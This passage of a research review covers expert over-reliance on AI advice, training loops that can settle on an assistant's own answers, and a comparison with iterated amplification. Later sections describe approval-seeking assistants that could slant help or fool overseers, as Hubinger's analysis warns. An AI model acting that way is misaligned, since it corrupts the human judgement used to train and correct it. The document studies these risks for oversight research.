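Half the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but they were no more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

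The successes in this experiment may not carry over to stronger models. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one. In 40 of these, they had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to the right option and argued for it. Neither would happen with a model that made the same mistake consistently.

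For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

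Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants who confirmed one of them may have counted it in favour of the conclusion.

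Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to support strong conclusions, but the assisted scores clustered close to GPT-4's own 75%, as one would expect if most people were following it. Following it would make a panel's verdicts less reliable even if average accuracy stayed the same, because a majority vote can't correct errors that most members share.

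Judges may also fail to notice that their minds have changed. In the experiment where Wu secretly swapped the responses that people had chosen, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Nine people reported no swaps at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants' explanations for swapped and genuine choices were similar in length and took about as long to write, so a developer could not use either measure to identify the altered choices. Some explanations still fitted the original choice, which suggests that people remembered it at some level without objecting. The experiment altered the record after people had decided. An assistant acts before the decision, so a specialist it has persuaded has even less to notice, because the recorded vote is the one they cast.

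AI judges do not solve this problem. Wu also told fifteen language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the resistance depended on the model being able to reread its earlier reasoning. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead reported the choices correctly but pressed the models to change them, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

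### Does expertise protect?

Most of these judges were online workers answering questions outside their own field. Specialists can weigh the assistant's advice against their own knowledge. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from medicine, because researchers can score doctors against known diagnoses.

Good advice can improve specialists' judgement considerably. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each and randomly assigned them to different kinds of help from GPT-4 or to none. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A bare diagnosis, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, produced gains too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the advantage came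 from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, while the first diagnosis on its ranked lists was right in 65%.

How often radiologists repeated GPT-4's mistakes also varied widely with the format. When its diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of those who had read its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis, and the share was similar among those who had seen only the diagnosis. Among those who had seen the ranked list, 63% to 80% gave the wrong diagnosis at the top. Some of them would have made the same mistake without help, but that cannot easily explain the difference between formats. Doctors list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but GPT-4's list did no better at making radiologists more independent than Sonnet's candidate answers did with online raters.

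*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded each doctor's answers before and after they saw an AI's advice, so changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong can both be counted. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

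In 171 cases CORA was right and the physician wrong, and the physician switched to the right answer in 64.3% of them. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA wrong, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 35.4% of them. At those rates, advice raises accuracy as long as the assistant is right in more than about 36% of the cases where only one of the two is right. CORA was right in 78% of them, well above that threshold. The physicians clearly did not accept its answers blindly, but if developers had trained CORA on the final answers, the advice would have removed 17 of the 48 corrections that the physicians could have supplied.

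When CORA was wrong, whether physicians kept the right answer depended a lot on its citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the errors with supportive-looking sources may also have been the more plausible ones. But the pattern resembles what happened to the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers, where evidence that fitted a wrong answer also made it harder to reject.

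Some trials have supplied wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians were offered error-free advice, and the other half were offered advice into which the researchers had put serious errors on three of the six cases. Physicians offered error-free advice got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice. If the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the gap there was about 29 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every physician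 had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest comparison between levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and came without arguments, so the experiment measures trust in a suggested answer rather than the effect of persuasion.

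Other medical studies found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often. Experience can reduce the benefits of advice as well as the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-written lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. The gains were much smaller when the lists were biased.

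Experts can also use an assistant too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians, so those with access left most of its potential help unused. Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions, cites one by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either arrangement.

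Expert labelling is closer to the way a panel would supply training data, but there is less evidence about it. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts extracted details of events from news reports, such as the people and places involved. They adopted the AI's suggestions 60% of the time and finished this part of the work 25% faster. The adoption rate alone does not show whether the experts relied too much on the AI, because it does not show how many of the adopted details were wrong.

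Expertise therefore reduces over-reliance without removing it, probably because it can give judges independent grounds for an answer. A radiologist who can see a tumour in the image has a reason to reject a report that there is none. The five specialists who lean only 60 to 40 towards "wait" have much less reason to reject an assistant's argument for "treat". The medical trials could not test questions like theirs, because scoring the doctors required a known diagnosis.

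## When does repeated training settle on the assistant's own answer?

Studies of over-reliance measure only how an assistant's suggestion affects the expert's verdict. The effect of many rounds of training depends on how often the experts follow the assistant and on what the training rewards. A toy model of the five specialists shows how these two factors interact. Its numbers are invented, and no real panel behaves this simply.

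### A model of the five specialists

In each round, the assistant suggests "treat" with probability p and "wait" otherwise, and all five specialists see the same suggestion. Each specialist adopts it with probability a. Those who don't adopt it judge alone and choose "treat" with probability m = 0.4, as before. Developers then train the next assistant on the results.

Suppose the developers use *imitation*, so that the next assistant suggests "treat" as often as individual specialists chose it. Then

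p(t+1) = a p(t) + (1 − a) m.

If a = 0.8 and the first assistant suggests "treat" 90% of the time, the next three values of p are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.656. Subtracting m from both sides shows where this is heading:

p(t+1) − m = a (p(t) − m).

Each round of training multiplies the gap between the assistant's rate of suggesting "treat" and the specialists' own rate by a. If a is below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero, and the assistant ends up suggesting "treat" 40% of the time, wherever it started. That rate is the only *fixed point*, meaning a rate that another round of training leaves unchanged. If a = 1, the specialists contribute nothing of their own, so every value of p is a fixed point and an assistant that starts at 90% stays there.

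The return can be slow. The gap takes about three rounds to halve at a = 0.8 and 69 rounds at a = 0.99. The return is slower still if the model imitates the panel's majority verdicts instead of the individual votes. At a = 0.8, each round then leaves 98% of the gap, because the majority of five specialists who usually follow the assistant almost always agrees with its suggestion. Halving the gap takes about 36 rounds. The assistant ends up suggesting "treat" 24% of the time, although an unassisted panel would choose it 32% of the time.

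Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the best-rewarded answer rather than towards a matching frequency. Taken to its limit, this becomes *majority-seeking*: the model always gives the answer that most often won the panel's majority in the last round. Suppose it now suggests "treat" every time. Each specialist chooses "treat" with probability a + (1 − a)m, and "treat" wins most majorities if this exceeds one half, which requires

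a > (0.5 − m) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.4 the threshold is one sixth. Above it, "treat" confirms itself, even though each specialist alone would lean towards "wait". "Wait" confirms itself at any level of influence, so above the threshold there are two fixed points, and which one the assistant reaches depends on where it starts. At a = 0.5, an assistant that at first suggests "treat" more than about 57% of the time ends up always suggesting it, while one that starts lower ends up always suggesting "wait".

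The more evenly a panel is split, the less influence it takes to move its verdict to the assistant's answer. The threshold is 0.375 when m = 0.2 and about 0.02 when m = 0.49. This is a problem because developers most need a panel for questions that divide the experts. The dermatology physicians who saw CORA's advice gave up a right answer in 35% of disagreements. If that rate applied in this model, it would be about twice the threshold at m = 0.4 and just below it at m = 0.2.

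Developers might also reward the assistant whenever a specialist agrees with its suggestion. Under this *approval-seeking* rule the starting point no longer matters, but it matters a great deal which suggestion is more persuasive. Suppose specialists adopt "treat" 60% of the time and "wait" only 30% of the time, perhaps because the case for acting is easier to make vivid. The approval rates are

- "treat": 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76
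- "wait": 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

The assistant earns more reward by suggesting "treat", which only a minority of specialists would choose alone. If specialists adopted both suggestions at the same rate, "wait" would always earn more. As before, the reward is the same if specialists adopt "treat" more often because the evidence for it really is better.

These results assume that the specialists adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often, never learn to distrust a bad assistant, and keep the same private view through every round. They also assume that the assistant influences the specialists only through its suggestion, that training is exact and uses only the latest round, and that nothing outside the panel ever reveals the right answer. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. CORA's physicians adopted right advice more readily than wrong advice, and in the majority-seeking case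 a wrong answer confirms itself only if the adoption rate for wrong advice is above the threshold. Assuming a fixed private view is probably too optimistic.

### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of training loops like these in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

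Write D(θ) for the data that appear once developers deploy a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's loss, or error, on a data point z. A model θ_S is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that θ_S produces:

θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

Retraining a stable model gives back the same model, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining. An *optimal* model θ_O has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data it would itself produce:

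θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by a given amount, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the loss function's slope can change. In the imitation example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is a. The condition becomes a < 1, which matches the direct calculation.

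Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A panel that always disagreed with the assistant would have the same effect on it. The theorem also doesn't cover majority-seeking, because a tiny change in the votes can flip the answer. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

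Risk scores in medicine could plausibly oscillate. If doctors treat the patients with high risk scores and the treatment works, those patients look safe in the next dataset. An updated score may then rank them as low-risk, and they lose the treatment that kept them safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows in a mathematical model that repeated updating leads the scores either to swing between two values in this way or to settle on predicting their own effect. The scores can perform worse even while the procedure for fitting them improves.

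### Why convergence does not mean correctness

Stability depends on how a model compares with the verdicts it helped to produce. Neither stability nor optimality requires those verdicts to be right.

The word "optimal" can be misleading here, as the panel example shows. Suppose p is also the model's forecast of each vote, scored by squared error. With a = 0.8, the stable model at p = 0.4 has an average error of 0.24. A model that always suggests "wait" has an average error of only 0.08, since the specialists then choose "treat" just 8% of the time. Always suggesting "treat" also has a lower error than the stable model, at 0.12. The model that always suggests "wait" is optimal because it makes the panel's votes predictable, but it does the most harm if "treat" is the right answer.

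Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together, but the guarantee weakens as the model's influence on the data grows. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining reliably leads to the only stable model, even though that model has the highest loss when each model is tested on the data that results from deploying it.

A stable model can also disagree with what people would have done without it. Imitation returns to the unassisted rate because each adopted suggestion replaces an independent judgement. But Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias shifts further in the direction of the forecast. With suitable numbers, a coin that would land heads 70% of the time without a forecast does so 75% of the time at the stable point. The forecast there is also 75%, so it is accurate even though it has increased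 the coin's original bias.

Checking forecasts against outcomes would not expose this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, however people respond to predictions, a forecaster can always find ones that match the outcomes they lead to. The resulting data look the same as if the forecaster had no influence. Yet such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and can be the worst available. The forecaster that advises a panel, and would be accurate whether it predicted 68% or 32%, is a simple case of the same problem.

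People can also lock themselves into a wrong answer. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a person who chooses repeatedly among several options and tends to register a favourite's failures as successes. With some probability, this person sticks with an inferior option forever. For a simpler, fixed bias, they proved that a record of choices alone cannot distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one in different circumstances. A long run of consistent verdicts may therefore be weak evidence that the panel has settled on the right answer.

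Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives more reason for optimism about where retraining ends. He assumes that outcomes contain a "stable signal", a component the model does not affect. If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. Imitation likewise still returns to m at a = 0.9. Hardt also proves that when the model's influence is much stronger, and developers penalise large predictions or rescale them after each round, retraining recovers how the options rank, though not their exact values.

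For an expert panel, the stable signal is what the specialists contribute without the assistant, including any mistakes they share. If "treat" is right for every patient in the example, imitation returns to a view that is wrong 60% of the time. Under this result, imitation keeps the assistant from displacing the panel's independent judgement, but it cannot make that judgement more accurate.

Convergence also depends on how developers handle old data. Hardt shows that keeping all of it makes convergence much slower. In the panel example with a = 0.8, a model trained only on the latest votes halves its gap in about three rounds. If developers pool the votes from every round, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so each further halving multiplies the total number of rounds needed by 32.

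Hardt's method for measuring a model's influence could be useful to developers whose loop has not yet settled. In the example, the assistant's rate went from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.72, changing by −0.10 and then −0.08. The ratio of these changes gives a = 0.8. The unassisted rate m is then (0.80 − 0.8 × 0.90) / 0.2 = 0.4, calculated without an unassisted panel. The method requires a and m to stay the same from round to round. It also needs the assistant's rate to have changed, so it doesn't work on a loop that has already settled.

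### Experiments that close the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes how a small human bias passed to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On new groups of faces, the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

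New participants then judged each group, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of the cases where its answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, also changed. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. When the researchers replaced the network with people trained on the same judgements, the bias did not grow.

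A further test shows why the network exaggerated. The researchers trained it on correct labels after switching enough of them to create a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", and its answers had the same 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. When a model can learn nothing else from the labels, always choosing the more common answer is the best way to match them. This is majority-seeking in a real network, although its training objective did not refer to a majority. Expert labels on questions without a clear answer may be noisy in a similar way.

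Glickman and Sharot stopped the experiment after one round and did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so the growth they measured might have continued, levelled off or reversed. Participants judged faces after a brief glimpse, with little to go on but impressions. In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, so the loop can also pass on good judgement.

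The change in people's initial answers is a problem for the panel model, which holds m fixed. Suppose the specialists' private view moves a fraction c of the way towards the assistant's in each round:

m(t+1) = m(t) + c (p(t) − m(t)).

Take imitation with a = 0.8 again, starting from p = 0.9 and m = 0.4. With c = 0.05, the assistant and the specialists meet at 50% instead of returning to 40%. With c = 0.1 they meet at 57%, so the specialists now favour "treat" even when they judge alone. It is not known whether experts' views would drift like this, or whether the drift would last beyond a working session.

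*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) comes closer to describing a loop that trains on assisted decisions. It plots the quality of people's assisted decisions against the quality of the model that helped them. Each new model is trained on those decisions, so it will be better than the last if people improved on the last model's answers, and worse if they made them worse. The process stops when the assisted decisions are exactly as good as the model's own answers. There may be several such points, and a company that cannot measure the truth cannot know which one it has reached.

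Researchers tested this with 1,408 online participants, who chose which of 18 items to pack into a knapsack to get the highest value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer against it. Participants reached about 91% of the maximum value without help, and 89% to 93% with help from models that reached 72% to 92% on their own. They did clearly better than the weak models but hardly better than the best one, which suggests that repeated training would settle at about 92%.

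The result is encouraging, though only slightly better than what people managed alone. Sühr and colleagues trained their models on optimal solutions, estimated the end point from a single round, and did not retrain on participants' answers. Participants could also see the total value of their own packing and of the model's, yet sometimes submitted the worse one. The five specialists have no such number, so they would find it harder to recognise a bad suggestion.

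In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), evidence arrives in every round and the group can still settle on a false belief. The mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, who each make their own noisy measurements of some quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs, and they learn from its summary. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's belief already contains its own, so both count the same evidence again and again. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group certainly settles on a false value when

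(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

For five specialists, trust of 0.45 in each direction is enough. Unlike in imitation, confidence builds up until new measurements count for almost nothing. Specialists who knew that the assistant had learnt from them could weaken this effect by discounting its agreement.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority", another language model that summarised the agents' opinions. In one run, opinions that began in two camps were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. In real chat logs, the variety of users' messages showed lasting drops after some new GPT versions appeared, but also increased over time in some cases. These changes could have had other causes, such as a shift in who was using the models or for what.

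Studies with several rounds of human involvement have mostly changed something other than a model's weights. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people repeatedly revised their instructions to a language model that labelled data, without seeing correct labels. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine of them, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Showing people the model's explanations made their own labels more alike. Agreement grew without a reliable gain in accuracy, much as one would expect if the loop has no external standard of correctness.

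Human participants may also slow convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. In the panel model, this would correspond to *a* being well below 1.

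Forecasting provides some evidence that human and AI judgement are not steadily merging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the kinds of question that language models and human forecasters got wrong. If people had been absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but their correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.28. The mix of questions may have changed between the two periods, so the fall does not show that forecasters resisted the models' influence.

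## How does this differ from the bootstrapping intended in iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification deliberately trains a model on answers it helped produce. A person answers questions with help from copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the person's answers by itself. Similar steps could move the five specialists from "wait" to "treat", but the method's inventors expected repetition to produce better answers than the person could reach alone. The two processes differ mainly in what the person asks the copies and what the copies are rewarded for.

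Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks too large for anyone to do or judge as a whole, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A human expert, H, splits the question into subquestions, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, and puts each to a copy of the model, X. H then weighs the answers and reaches a conclusion. Amplify^H(X) denotes the combined system of H and the copies, and X learns from this system as an ordinary model would learn from H.

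### How the training works

Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and developers record each subquestion, each subanswer and H's conclusion.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those conclusions directly, without asking any subquestions.

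H′ is meant to save human labour. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. Its conclusions are predictions of H's verdicts, so most of what X learns comes from questions that H never saw. Developers have to keep retraining H′ because X's subanswers change during training, and H′ must predict how H would respond to the new ones.

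At first, X answers at random and can't help H. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns those answers too. Amplify^H(X) remains slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning to match it. If all goes well, X eventually approximates a very large team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers by a very different method.

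All this depends on H and several copies of X doing better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together did only 10% better than one, X would still have something to learn from them.

### Experiments without people

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five tasks with known solutions, using a hand-written program in place of H. The table shows how the program split each kind of question and how many times the training process called it.

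| Task | How the program split a question | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many rounds of a fixed shuffle | Ask where half the rounds take it, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by earlier variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
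| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all the entries that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank in each possible way, ask for both totals and add them | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learnt the same tasks at worst modestly more slowly, using about twice as much computation per question. It never saw the correct answers to the full questions, but the program could look up basic facts, such as where one round of the shuffle sends an item, and always got the right answer.

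These results show that a model can learn from a target that moves as the model improves. They provide little evidence about people, because the program that stood in for a person split every question correctly, never misread a subanswer and could not be persuaded of anything. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using a real person would have added complications, which the team left for later. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples of H's decisions.

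### What AlphaZero has that amplification lacks

Christiano and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would choose directly. The network then learns to imitate the search, the improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

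The network also learns from the result of the game. Silver (2017) gives the quantity that training minimises as

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's, so the middle term trains the network to imitate the search. The last term discourages large network parameters θ. In the first term, v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of the game determine z. Suppose the network forecasts 0.9 for a position and then loses the game. The first term is 3.61, and training lowers the forecast even if the search rated the position highly.

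Amplification keeps the imitation but has nothing that corresponds to z, the outcome of the game. If H and X agree on a bad transit design, there is no final score to correct them. The same is true when the specialists and their assistant agree on "treat" and no later event reveals the right answer. OpenAI describes AlphaZero's approach as reinforcing a training signal that already exists, whereas amplification has to build one from scratch.

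Without a score, the human has more work to do. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, explains that when AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, overrates a bad position, its search steers towards it. The program then corrects the mistake when the positions that follow turn out worse than it predicted. In amplification, the human overseer has to correct such mistakes. Imitation will always introduce some errors, and AlexMennen argues that the next round of human oversight must be able to repair them.

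### Why a well-founded loop has only one answer

Without a final score, amplification relies on the structure of the questions. Suppose H answers a question Q by asking subquestions Q₁ to Q_k and combining the answers by a fixed method h:

A(Q) = h(Q, A(Q₁), …, A(Q_k)).

A set of answers is *consistent* if it satisfies this equation for every question. X's answers are then the same as those H would reach with X's help, so a consistent set is a fixed point of amplification.

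There is exactly one consistent set of answers if every subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, every chain of subquestions ends, and H answers the last ones alone. If two consistent sets differed, there would be a smallest question on which they differed. They would agree on all its subquestions, because those are smaller. H would then combine the same subanswers in the same way and get the same answer, so the sets can't differ on that question. Mathematicians call an ordering with no endless descent *well-founded*.

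Simple addition shows how training reaches the consistent set. Suppose H can add only two numbers, and an untrained X answers 9 to everything. To find 3 + 5 + 2 + 6, H asks X for 3 + 5 and for 2 + 6, gets 9 both times and answers 18. When asked for 3 + 5 alone, H answers 8 without help. X trains on H's answers to both kinds of question, so in the next round it answers 8 for each half of the longer sum, and H gets 16, which no longer depends on X's original 9s. One round later, H can add eight numbers with X's help.

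The example also shows why X's developers must train it on the subquestions as well as on the questions they care about. If training never included sums of two numbers, X could keep answering them with 9.

Questions that depend on each other can have more than one consistent set of answers. Suppose two trials reached the same result, and H counts each as reliable if the other is. "Both are reliable" and "neither is reliable" are then both consistent, and if X starts with either view, training won't change it. If X starts by trusting trial A but not trial B, its answers swap in every round. H could avoid this circularity by asking how trial A assigned its patients to treatments, because the answer doesn't depend on trial B.

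The imitation model of the five specialists is also circular. Each specialist in effect asks the assistant the original question, "treat or wait?", and the assistant learnt its answer from earlier specialists who had asked it the same thing. But as long as specialists sometimes judge alone, every chain of consultations eventually ends in an independent judgement, so the assistant's rate returns to the specialists' own.

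The 2018 experiments also contained a circular question. To find the first step of a route through the network, the program asked a copy of X for that same first step. It then compared the reply with an alternative, either another copy's answer or a random neighbouring point, and checked that both were next to the starting point. These checks made it hard for a wrong answer to be self-confirming. Shrinking subquestions are enough to guarantee only one consistent set of answers, but outside facts can sometimes also ensure this.

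A single consistent set of answers can still be wrong. If H believes that 3 + 5 is 9, every longer sum that contains 3 + 5 will be off by one. The argument shows only that the result depends on H's method, not on X's first guesses.

According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), if X learns purely by imitation, the limit of the process is an imaginary tree of people who answer questions by consulting the people below them. Christiano named this tree HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a kind of hypothetical verdict, and it is attractive because every judgement in the tree comes from a person. But X would reach it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

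### What open deliberation can break

The uniqueness argument needs the subquestions to shrink and the method of combining answers to stay the same. The copies must also gain nothing from influencing H's conclusion, or training could teach them to steer it. A free discussion between the specialists and an assistant can violate all these conditions.

A specialist might ask how many patients died in each of the six trials, or whether this patient would have qualified for them. Those questions are narrower than "treat or wait?", and anyone can check the answers in the published reports. But in an open discussion, a specialist may also ask "What would you do?", which repeats the original question, or "What matters most in a case like this?", which may be harder than the original. The assistant may answer either one using what it learnt from earlier verdicts, which were themselves based on its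 earlier advice.

The discussion may also change how the specialists combine the facts. Suppose they would choose "treat" only for a gain of at least 12 months of life. The trials show a gain of six, so their verdict is "wait". If the assistant persuades them that three months is enough, the same trials lead to "treat". The next assistant learns from that verdict that a small gain is worthwhile, and proposes three months again. An assistant that started with 12 months could have confirmed that figure in the same way. The process can therefore reach either of two consistent outcomes, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

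The specialists should sometimes change their method. A 12-month threshold may be far too strict for a treatment with few side effects, and an assistant that says so is giving good advice. Keeping the method fixed prevents this form of self-confirmation, but it also prevents the panel from learning that its method was poor.

Amplification doesn't guarantee a fixed method either. Christiano and colleagues hope the model X will learn the human expert H's value judgements as well as H's factual ones, and they expect X may eventually help choose subquestions and weigh the answers. This need not be circular if H poses the weighing as a narrower question and answers it in a settled way. But as X supplies more of the method, H's own judgement determines less of the result.

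The rewards also differ. Suppose a copy of X has to say how many patients died in the fourth trial. In the 2018 design, X learns to match the answer H would give to that question with help, and it earns nothing extra if H goes on to choose "treat". By contrast, an assistant rewarded for agreeing with the panel can gain by slanting the help it gives them.

Using separate copies gives some further protection. A copy that sees only the question about deaths may not know whether a high number would favour "treat" or "wait", so it has little chance to slant the answer. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with debate, in which a debater trained to defend one answer to the main question also answers the subquestions. But separation doesn't stop leakage, because every copy may misread the fourth trial in the same way.

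### Does the contrast survive real people?

Over-reliance threatens amplification as well, because H still has to read what X writes. X learns by imitating H working with copies of X, so it gains nothing unless they do better than X alone. People working with AI often do no better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues call the results of AI-assisted evaluation promising but mixed. They note that OpenAI's code critic did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

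Most such studies gave people an answer or critique covering the whole problem, whereas amplification gives them answers to smaller questions. Gemini's sub-questions were closer to amplification, and raters who used them also did much worse where the model was wrong. But Gemini chose those sub-questions, whereas in amplification H chooses them, at least at first. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a risk in letting X choose the sub-questions than of a risk when H chooses them.

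The contrast also weakens if developers replace imitation with reward. Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation in their experiments, but they expected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and training X to maximise it. Hubinger analyses a version in which X is trained to maximise the approval of H, who has X's help. The limit of this process is generally not HCH, but a tree of people who consult models trained to maximise approval. X therefore has a direct incentive to fool H.

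One good reason to want reward anyway is that people often recognise a good idea more easily than they produce one. A model trained for approval might therefore find arguments that no person would have thought of, but it might also find arguments that merely sound convincing. Hubinger warns that if such ideas take a long time to fail, the method will look better than it is. Exact imitation of a person would avoid the incentive to deceive, but Christiano did not think it was plausible and looked instead to stronger overseers and checks on the model's reasoning.

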